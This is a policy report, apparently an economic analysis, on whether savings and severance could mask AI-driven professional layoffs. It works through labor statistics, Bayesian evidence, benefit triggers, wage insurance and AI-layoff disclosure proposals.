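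The law requires WARN notices whatever the reason for a layoff, so they can be counted without knowing the employer's motive. They usually come two months before the last day of work. But each state collects its own, and many professional layoffs are too small to require one. The notices would give good early warning of mass layoffs at big companies but almost no warning of small, repeated cuts.

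### Payrolls and unemployment

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The margin of error on a monthly change is about 122,000 in either direction, so the true figure could be between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000.

Revisions to the monthly payroll figures can be as large as the job gains first reported. BLS first reported that employers had added 29,000 jobs in September, then raised the figure to 60,000 a month later. In December it cut the figure to 3,000, as Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows. Anyone looking for AI layoffs in the payroll figures has to wait at least two months for a number to settle.

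High interest rates and inflation may have contributed to November's weak jobs figure by making employers cautious, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker noted that job growth had averaged 47,000 over three months. With almost no net immigration, that is enough to stop unemployment from rising. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, but this doesn't mean that more people found work, because the labor force shrank by 178,000 and the number of unemployed people fell by about as much.

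Industry figures are more useful than the national total because AI can do more of the work in some industries than in others. The next table compares payrolls in October 2025 and October 2026, using the figures BLS published in November.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (includes software publishing, telecoms and media) | 2,853,000 | 2,734,000 | −4.2% |
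| Insurance | 3,007,500 | 2,917,800 | −3.0% |
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Accounting and payroll services | 1,126,400 | 1,125,900 | 0.0% |
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
| Management and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,905,700 | +2.5% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1,736,800 | 1,787,000 | +2.9% |

If AI were already displacing professionals in large numbers, employment in law, consulting and engineering would probably not be growing. AI could explain the losses in information and insurance, but telecoms and film account for almost half of the decline in information, and neither is an obvious case of AI replacing office staff. The table also counts workers by industry rather than occupation, so an accountant who works for a hospital appears under health care.

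The household survey, which BLS uses to calculate unemployment, sorts people by occupation. In October the unemployment rate was 2.1% for managers and professionals and 3.7% for office and administrative staff. Among managers and professionals, 1.6 million people were looking for work and 73.8 million had jobs.

A wave of professional layoffs would change this rate far more than it would change consumer spending. In the earlier example, 720,000 displaced professional households reduced national spending by 0.09% after eighteen months. If 720,000 people moved from work to unemployment, the rate for managers and professionals would rise from 2.1% to 3.1%. If half of them had found other work, it would still reach 2.6%. Severance doesn't delay this rise if people start looking for work at once, because the survey counts them as unemployed whether or not they receive severance pay or benefits.

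The survey doesn't count professionals who take worse work as unemployed. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week, or worked in their own business, counts as employed. Citrini's product manager would count as employed as soon as she started driving for Uber. If she later gave up driving and looked for work, the survey would classify her by her last job, as an unemployed transport worker.

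There is no sign yet of a rush into freelancing. The number of unincorporated self-employed people was 9.4 million in October, the same as in June, although that includes plumbers and farmers as well as consultants. Average hourly pay rose 3.1% in the year to October while consumer prices rose 3.8%, so an average hour of work bought slightly less. This could happen if many displaced people took lower-paid jobs or if raises lagged behind inflation. The second explanation seems more likely when the gap affects workers of every kind.

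### Claims and long searches

Initial claims for unemployment benefits were 181,000 shortly before Thanksgiving. Holidays distort weekly claims, but a four-week average would smooth out most of the distortion. The larger problem is that professionals may claim late or not at all.

Continuing claims also fall when people's benefits run out, even though they haven't found jobs. The worker in Household A would run out of benefits in December, and the count would drop by one while she was still out of work. In a long slump among professionals, continuing claims could fall just as families ran out of money.

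Many of these people are counted as long-term unemployed, which means they have looked for work for at least 27 weeks. In October 2026 this group numbered 2.0 million, or 27.6% of the unemployed. The share was 22.3% in December 2024 and 26.0% in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *26.0 percent of the unemployed had been out of work 27 weeks* (2026).

This is among the most worrying of the current readings because it suggests that people who lose a job are taking longer to find another, even with unemployment near 4%. In October, the median search had lasted 11.9 weeks so far, but the average was 27.1 weeks because a minority had been looking for a very long time. A similar minority accounted for the worst losses after the German plant closures.

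BLS's monthly report doesn't split long-term unemployment by education. There were 1.75 million unemployed graduates aged 25 or over in October. If they were as likely as other unemployed people to have been searching for at least six months, about 480,000 were long-term unemployed, or 0.7% of graduates in the labor force. A breakdown by education would show whether that guess is too low. Without it, the rise in long-term unemployment could come from slow hiring in any occupation.

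The measure also leaves out time when people aren't looking for work. A professional who takes three months off on severance starts the 27-week count only when she begins to look. One who gives up looking leaves the count and joins the 6.0 million people who want a job but aren't counted as unemployed.

### Taxes, balances and debts

Income-tax withholding gives more weight to professionals than any headcount does. An employer withholds about $32,000 a year in federal income tax from a single worker who earns $180,000 and takes the standard deduction, and about $3,800 from one who earns $50,000. Losing one $180,000 professional job therefore lowers withholding more than losing eight $50,000 clerical jobs.

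But high earners also make withholding noisy. Employers withhold tax from bonuses and share awards, so a good year on the stock market can raise receipts while companies cut staff. Severance also raises receipts in the month employers pay it. The series works best as a check on payrolls. If payrolls held steady while withholding fell for several months, people might be moving into lower-paid work.

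Bank records show a job loss within weeks, when salary deposits stop, but balances are less helpful at first because Household A's balance would keep rising until the severance ended. National averages are almost useless, since JPMorgan Chase found that the median cash buffer hardly changed in the years before the pandemic, even though unemployment fell considerably. Only banks and the researchers who work with them can follow the accounts of people who have lost a salary.

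The remaining financial series would show these job losses late, and they mostly reflect people other than laid-off professionals. Few people cash out retirement money or put much more on their credit cards after a layoff, and the Danish workers who lost their jobs rarely fell behind on their debts. A rise in card debt or arrears in the United States in 2026 would more likely come from inflation and lower-income families than from laid-off managers.

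Headline consumer spending figures are in dollars, so anyone using steady spending as evidence should adjust it for inflation first. In October, prices were 3.8% higher than a year before, so households that spent 3% more were buying less.

### What steady spending is worth as evidence

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has recently caused very large layoffs among professionals, and spending then turns out to be steady. How much they should lower their estimate depends on how likely steady spending would be with the layoffs and without them. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

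If the layoffs began two quarters ago, most of the households would still have severance or savings, so steady spending might be 80% likely. Without the layoffs it might be 95% likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

0.20 × 0.80 ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.16 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 17%

The estimate barely changes. But if the layoffs began six quarters ago, many households would have run out of money, and steady spending might be only 30% likely. The probability then falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.82, or about 7%.

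The size of the layoffs matters as much as their timing. The 30% figure applies to a shock of roughly 450,000 households a month, which in the earlier calculation reduced national spending by 1% within eighteen months. At 40,000 a month, the effect would be too small to notice, and the chance of steady spending would be perhaps 94%, almost the same as without any layoffs.

| Layoffs under consideration | Chance of steady spending if they happened | Probability of the layoffs after seeing steady spending |
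|---|---|---|
| Very large, began two quarters ago | 80% | 17% |
| Very large, began six quarters ago | 30% | 7% |
| 40,000 a month, began six quarters ago | 94% | 20% |

Steady spending is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge wave of layoffs that began long ago, but poor evidence against a recent wave and no evidence against a slow one.

With the same numbers, weak spending would be 20% likely if there had been very large layoffs two quarters ago and 5% likely if there had not, so seeing it would raise the probability of such layoffs from 20% to 50%. That seems too big a jump, since spending also weakens when share prices fall or inflation rises. The 95% chance of steady spending without such layoffs is therefore probably too high, and a lower figure would make steady spending even weaker evidence against them.

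A better statistic helps more than waiting. Two quarters of layoffs at 450,000 a month would put 2.7 million professionals out of work. Even if half had already found other jobs, the unemployment rate for managers and professionals would be about 3.9%, not 2.1%. If a rate as low as 2.1% were 30% likely after such layoffs and 90% likely without them, seeing it would lower the probability of such layoffs from 20% to about 8%, almost as much as six quarters of steady spending would. The 30% is deliberately high to allow for a great deal of hidden job loss.

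### An explanation that fits any data

Steady spending can mislead people into thinking that nothing is wrong, but treating every healthy figure as further proof of hidden job losses is also a mistake. Someone who explains low jobless claims by severance, low unemployment by freelancing and steady spending by savings can go on believing in hidden losses however healthy the figures are.

Savings and severance can mask layoffs, which makes steady spending only weak evidence against them, but masking can't make steady spending evidence for them. In every row of the table above, steady spending lowers the probability of large job losses or leaves it unchanged. Evidence of large hidden job losses has to come from other data, such as a rise in WARN notices or in long job searches among graduates.

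Each excuse also implies something that researchers could look for.

| Healthy figure | Proposed explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Low initial claims | Severance delays them | Layoff notices rise first, and claims follow within months |
| Low unemployment | People are freelancing | Self-employment rises |
| Growing payrolls | New jobs pay less | Rehired professionals earn much less than before |
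| Steady spending | Households live on savings | Balances fall among people who have lost a salary |

Most of the evidence so far doesn't support these explanations. Self-employment was no higher in October than in June. Announced job cuts outside government were lower than in 2025, although they rose in technology and insurance. Brookings describes work by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who found in the household survey that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. That finding is limited, though, because the survey counts a former manager with a few hours of consulting as employed. Brookings also reports that the mix of occupations was changing about as fast as in the early years of office computers and the commercial internet.

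Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and warns that lasting effects could take years to appear. Slow displacement would also be hard to see for a reason unrelated to savings. The base case in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) is that AI raises unemployment by 0.6 percentage points if companies adopt it over ten years. That averages 0.06 points a year, which would go unnoticed because the margin of error on a single month's change in the rate is about 0.3 points.

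Anyone who argues that savings and severance are hiding AI job losses should say when they think the layoffs began, because savings run out. Professional households with one salary can cover about three to nine months of expenses after losing it. If large layoffs began in early 2025, many of those households would have run out of money before the end of that year. The claim would be impossible to test if its supporters chose a later start date each time the data showed no sign of job losses.

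Steady hiring of professionals over several quarters would count strongly against large-scale displacement, because it would show that employers still needed the work done and that people who lost their jobs had others to move into. One strong month wouldn't be enough, because the series for professional and business services varies a lot from month to month.

Bank balances could show more directly whether savings are hiding job losses. If a household loses a salary and keeps spending as before, its balance has to fall unless it borrows, sells something or finds new income. Household A's balance would roughly halve in the three months after her severance ended. If JPMorgan Chase or another bank found that professionals' balances were stable six months after their salary deposits stopped, they would have either found new income or cut their spending, and savings wouldn't be hiding anything.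 Researchers would also need to look at spending in the same accounts, since deep cuts would mean hardship that the balance alone didn't show.

The strongest evidence against the claim would be that laid-off professionals quickly find new jobs at similar pay. Among the unemployment benefit recipients in Ganong and Noel's study, the job-finding rate implied that about half would have work after three months. If laid-off professionals did as well, and most earned within 10% of their old salary, there would be little lasting loss for savings to cover. If only 5% a month found comparable work, nearly 86% would still be looking after three months and 63% after nine, and a low national unemployment rate would be much less reassuring. State payroll records like those Lachowska and colleagues used in Washington could show which case is closer to the truth, because they track the same people across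 employers and record what each job pays.

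## What savings mean for the timing of policy

Better statistics would shorten only part of the wait for government help. Once officials notice a wave of layoffs, Congress still has to pass a law, and the states, which run unemployment insurance, have to pay out the money. A household's savings have to last until that money arrives.

### How long help has taken

The 2007–09 recession began in December 2007. Congress responded to the weakening economy with tax rebates in February 2008, but Democrats failed to get longer unemployment benefits into the same law. President George W. Bush signed a 13-week extension on June 30, and payments began in July. The committee of economists that dates US recessions didn't announce this one until December 2008.

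The shock of 2020 was obvious. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits on March 27, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency, and the first payments arrived in April. The main problems were in the states. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, notes in a policy framework on AI and jobs that many states run their benefits on old computer systems. During the pandemic, these systems took months to handle emergency extensions, and states made billions of dollars in improper payments.

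The $600 weekly unemployment supplement expired at the end of July 2020. In *Spending and Job Search Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2021) found from Chase bank records that spending by unemployed households fell at once and rebounded about a month later, when a temporary $300 supplement arrived. The new supplement lasted six weeks. Congress didn't agree on another until late December, although it was well known that millions of people were out of work.

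| Episode | Recognizing | Deciding | Delivering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer benefits, 2008 | 2 months | 5 months | Weeks | About 7 months |
| $600 supplement, 2020 | Days | 2 weeks | Weeks in many states, months in some | 1 month or more |
| Replacing the $600 after it lapsed | None needed | 5 months | Weeks | 5 months or more |

An AI shock would probably take longer to recognize than either recession, because unemployment might rise slowly and economists would disagree about the cause. If recognition took six months, the decision five and delivery three, help would arrive after fourteen months. The next table applies that delay and the two historical ones to the households from the earlier estimate, assuming all were laid off at the start of the wave.

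| Household | Money runs out | Regular UI ends | Help after 1 month | Help after 7 months | Help after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: one earner, $8,000, no severance | 1.1 months | 6 months | Barely in time | 6 months late | 13 months late |
| Clerical worker with two months of cover | 2 months | 6 months | In time | 5 months late | 12 months late |
| A: one earner, $40,000, three months' severance | 9.2 months | 9 months | In time | In time | 5 months late |
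| C: as A, with a partner's pay | 17.1 months | 9 months | In time | In time | In time |

A delay like the one in 2008 would hurt the clerical worker and B but not A. If the delay lasted fourteen months, A would go five months without savings or benefits.

Only people laid off early in the wave face the whole delay. If help took fourteen months to arrive, a household like A would run out of money before then only if the layoff came in roughly the first five months. At 40,000 layoffs a month, that is about 190,000 households. If 19% of those still out of work found jobs each month, about 30,000 households would run out of money before finding work. If only 5% did, about 120,000 would.

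### Time to learn, or time lost

Savings and severance could give a government time to choose a better policy. A lives on severance for the first three months of her search and mostly on savings for the next six. Employers report wages to the states every quarter, so nine months is long enough for two or three rounds of payroll records to show whether people like her are finding similar jobs, taking pay cuts or finding nothing, and each outcome calls for a different policy.

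In Citrini's scenario the same months go to waste, because the consumer data look fine until the savings are gone.

Steady spending would delay policy only if policymakers were waiting for spending data to fall, and there is little sign that they are. Most of the proposals described below depend on unemployment, which savings don't hide. Members of Congress also introduced bills on AI job losses in 2026, when unemployment was near 4%, but they didn't have the votes to pass them. Savings could still delay policy by keeping professionals quiet, since a family that can pay its mortgage has less reason to call its senator.

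The more serious problem is that laid-off managers can go longer without help than their assistants can. If AI displaced both groups at once, a government that timed its response to the managers' needs would help the assistants about half a year too late.

### The case for acting early

Laid-off workers' earnings losses last for decades and are nearly three times as large if they lose their jobs when unemployment is above 8% rather than below 5%. Keeping a slump from getting that deep would therefore protect future pay as well as current spending. But benefits only support demand and don't bring back an occupation that employers no longer need, so this argument is stronger for a short shock than for a lasting one.

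A second argument is that workers who moved quickly after the German plant closures did best, though pushing others to move quickly may not produce the same result. Anthropic cites evaluations in which career counseling and job search help modestly raised earnings.

According to Anthropic, the evidence on retraining is mixed for traditional government programs but better for short courses for particular employers and sectors, which have raised incomes significantly. In *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto (2025) warns that it is hard to predict which skills AI won't affect, and that retraining works less well if AI disrupts many sectors at once.

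Retraining also has to start early to be affordable. If A looked for work for six months before enrolling in a nine-month course, her money would run out about three months into the course. Her money would last to the end if she enrolled on the day she was laid off, but few people would give up on their profession that soon.

The best case for acting early is that states need years to replace old benefit systems, and a faster system would be useful in any recession. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* makes the same point about the whole safety net, which helps people who lose a job for any reason. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to pass policies that would help workers today.

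### The case for waiting

Nobody has yet shown that AI is causing large job losses. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. A month earlier, the company's chief executive had suggested that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. If high interest rates explain weak hiring, a tax on automation would be the wrong remedy.

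That is a good reason to hold off on measures aimed at AI, but it has little bearing on unemployment insurance, which pays people whatever caused the layoff. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors strengthening general programs like this because nobody knows which workers AI will displace. Policymakers could easily design help for young workers and then find that mid-career workers needed it more.

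Another objection is that the money would go to people who don't need it. C would collect $1,950 a month in California despite having enough to last seventeen months. A savings test would exclude C, but it would also slow payments and penalize people for having saved. Paying benefits for longer is a simpler way to direct money to people who need it, because most people with good job prospects have left the program by the time the extra weeks begin.

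The third worry is that benefits make people search less hard for work. Ganong, Greig and colleagues report a usual estimate of about 0.5, meaning that a 10% rise in benefits lengthens unemployment by 5%, or one week in a twenty-week search. They estimated 0.02 or less for the pandemic, when looking for work was unusually hard. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, describes these effects as generally limited and less of a concern if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy. The effects should also be weak for A, since few people would turn down a professional salary for benefits worth 13% of it.

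The Department of Labor proposed a stricter job-search rule in November. *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) would generally require claimants to complete at least five job-search activities a week. That could discourage more professionals from claiming benefits, making claims figures a worse guide to layoffs.

### Which statistic should trigger aid

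An automatic trigger removes the slowest stage of the 2008 response, because Congress makes the decision in advance. The Extended Benefits program has worked this way since 1970, adding weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic points out that the program's triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

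The only trigger every state must use is the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers claiming benefits, which must reach at least 5%. It works poorly for professional layoffs because many professionals claim late or not at all.

The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden, would extend benefits based mainly on the total unemployment rate, which counts everyone looking for work. It would add 13 weeks of benefits when the rate's three-month average reached 5.5% in a state or nationally, 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. It would also add 13 weeks whenever the national average rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year, a test economists call the Sahm rule.

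The table estimates when such triggers would fire, starting from 4% unemployment in a labor force of about 170 million. The fast wave is 450,000 professional layoffs a month and the slow one is 40,000. Both assume that half of the displaced workers find new jobs immediately and the rest keep looking. The estimates leave out knock-on layoffs, which would bring the dates forward.

| Trigger | Fast wave | Slow wave |
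|---|---|---|
| National unemployment up 0.5 points within a year | 5 months | Never |
| National unemployment of 5.5% | 13 months | More than 10 years |
| National unemployment of 8.5% | 35 months | More than 30 years |
| National unemployment of 10% | 46 months | More than 40 years |

In the fast wave, the half-point trigger would fire before anyone in the household table ran out of regular benefits. The 5.5% trigger would fire too late for A, whose benefits end after nine months. In the slow wave, only a narrower statistic could help, such as the unemployment rate for managers and professionals. If none of the 40,000 found work, that rate would rise by half a point in about eleven months. If half of them did, it wouldn't rise that much within a year.

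A sensitive trigger sometimes gives a false alarm. The Sahm rule did so in the summer of 2024, when it signaled a recession that did not follow. A false alarm costs fairly little, because the money goes to extra benefits for people who have already been looking for work for six months.

Lawmakers and AI companies have proposed several other ways to tie aid to the state of the labor market. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents Wyden's newer plan as preparation for AI job losses. The plan builds on the 2025 bill and adds "Transition Wages" for displaced workers who retrain. Like the earlier bill, it includes an allowance for job seekers whom regular benefits miss, such as gig workers. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once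 unemployment reached 8.5%.

Anthropic's proposal is also tied to the unemployment rate and has three levels of response. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* is the only one of these proposals tied to disruption from AI. It would expand cash aid, training and wage insurance when that disruption passed "defined thresholds." The aid would start without new legislation and wind down as the labor market recovered, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*.

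| Proposal | Trigger | Aid | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's 2025 bill | Unemployment of 5.5% to 8.5%, or a half-point rise | 13 to 52 extra weeks of UI | In committee since July 2025 |
| Wyden's 2026 plan | 8.5% unemployment for the longest benefits | UI for up to 52 weeks | Draft text, with three Democratic co-sponsors |
| Anthropic's framework | Unemployment of about 5% | Wage insurance, training grants, capital accounts | Company proposal, June 2026 |
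| | About 10% | Longer UI, payments after it ends | |
| | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support | |
| OpenAI's ideas | AI disruption, with no figures given | Cash, training, wage insurance | Exploratory |

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company had received more than 400 responses by June and was choosing whom to fund for further research. This Congress is very unlikely to pass the two Wyden bills before it ends in January 2027, when they would lapse.

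Anthropic's second level would come far too late as a trigger for longer benefits, because even the fast wave would take nearly four years to push unemployment to 10%. The company recommends making extensions automatic, and it wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labor force participation as well. But it gives no numbers for these measures, and its list includes no measure of professional jobs.

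OpenAI's trigger has a different weakness, because someone has to decide which job losses AI caused. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares OpenAI's aid for particular industries to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Those workers had to show that trade caused their job losses before they could get help. Proving that AI was the cause would be harder, and workers would be using up their savings in the meantime.

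### Longer benefits or higher ones

Ganong and Noel estimated that extending unemployment benefits does about four times as much to steady household spending as raising them. Spending is lowest after benefits run out, so an extra dollar helps most then.

Longer benefits also cost less than they appear to. If 19% of those still searching find work each month, only 28% of claimants are still searching after six months. Paying California's $450 a week for another six months would therefore cost about $2,100 for each person who starts a claim. For the same money, the state could raise the benefit to about $577 a week for the first six months.

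Neither change would help A much. Six more months of benefits at $450 a week would make her savings last only two days longer, though after that she would have $1,950 a month instead of nothing. Higher benefits would give her more time. Wyden's new plan, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would have states replace at least 75% of past wages, up to a cap of at least two thirds of the state's average wage. If that average were $1,500 a week, A could collect $1,000 a week, and her money would last 10.8 months instead of 9.2.

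The clerical worker on $50,000 would gain far more. Her benefit would rise from $450 to $721 a week, which, before tax, would cover all but $275 of her monthly spending. Her $1,000 in savings would then last more than three months instead of three weeks.

The pandemic was the largest test of higher benefits. The $600 supplement replaced 145% of lost income for the median recipient, and unemployed households spent more than before they lost their jobs. Ganong, Greig and colleagues estimate that the supplement raised total US spending by 2.0–2.6% between April and July 2020 and lowered employment by only 0.2–0.4%. Households spent 29 to 43 cents of each extra dollar within a month, even when earlier payments had left them with substantial savings.

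This supports quick, generous help in a sudden slump, but the authors warn that the results may not carry over to other recessions. In May 2020, 75% of people leaving unemployment benefits went back to their old employer, compared with about 20% in normal times. Professionals replaced by AI could expect few such recalls. The supplement also replaced a much smaller share of professionals' pay. Someone earning $180,000 in California would have received $1,050 a week in total, or 30% of her old pay.

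### Wage insurance

Unemployment insurance stops when someone takes a job, even at much lower pay. Wage insurance starts at that point and makes up part of the difference between the old and new pay for a limited time, so it is better suited to a lasting loss of earnings.

The main US evidence on wage insurance comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, which studies the insurance that Trade Adjustment Assistance offered to workers aged 50 and over. The program paid half of the gap between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, to people earning less than $50,000 in the new job. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The extra tax and the savings on unemployment benefits covered the program's cost.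 Anthropic cites the study in support of wage insurance but says that Canadian and German evidence is less encouraging.

The old program would have excluded A because her new salary would be far above $50,000. Without that limit, but with the same $10,000 cap, she would receive about $417 a month for two years after taking the job at 30% less take-home pay. That would cover a quarter of her monthly shortfall and make her savings last 36 months after the layoff instead of 30. Finding the job one month sooner would save her another $5,400. Most of the value of wage insurance for her would come from any encouragement it gave her to accept an offer early.

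Wage insurance would steady her household's spending and so hide the job loss for longer. But it would also create a record of pay cuts that employment figures miss, because applicants would have to report both their old and new salaries.

None of these tools is designed for an economy with permanently fewer jobs. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would require other policies. Anthropic suggests that if displacement lasted for years, benefits should move toward a common floor instead of following past pay, which would leave high earners with the largest cuts.

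### Making employers disclose AI layoffs

Several governments are trying to recognize AI job losses sooner by asking employers about them directly. New York added a question about AI to its WARN notices in 2025. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer has cited AI in a notice in the year since. Over roughly the same period, employers across the country publicly blamed AI for well over 100,000 job cuts.

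Given those announcements, some layoffs in New York probably did involve AI, and companies were probably more cautious on a legal form than with investors. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." The New York figure is therefore almost no evidence that AI isn't displacing anyone, and a policy trigger that depended on it would never have fired.

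Other states are going ahead with similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's will start in July 2027 and require the state to publish a summary of technological displacement every quarter. California's law doesn't change the 60-day notice period or the size of layoff that requires notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so small cuts will still go unreported. New York's legislature has also passed a bill that may require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). As of late August, the governor had not signed it.

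The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner. Every quarter, public companies and federal agencies would report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacant jobs they had decided not to fill. The Labor Department would decide which private companies must also report. The bill has been in committee since November 2025, and House members introduced their own version in June 2026.

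Counting unfilled jobs is the bill's best feature, since most of the shortfall in white-collar work so far seems to come from weak hiring. The figures would also be published reasonably quickly. In the earlier example of an insurer whose staff leave at the start of April, the government would have to publish the second-quarter layoffs by the end of August, before A's savings ran out the following January. But employers would still judge for themselves whether a layoff was "substantially due" to AI, a judgment that New York employers have avoided making.

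Some measures don't depend on an employer's explanation. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) described a request from senators to add AI questions to the monthly household survey, and to have the survey of job openings ask about the occupations and wages of people who are hired or leave. The wage questions would be more valuable because they could show whether companies were hiring professionals at lower pay, even if no company mentioned AI.
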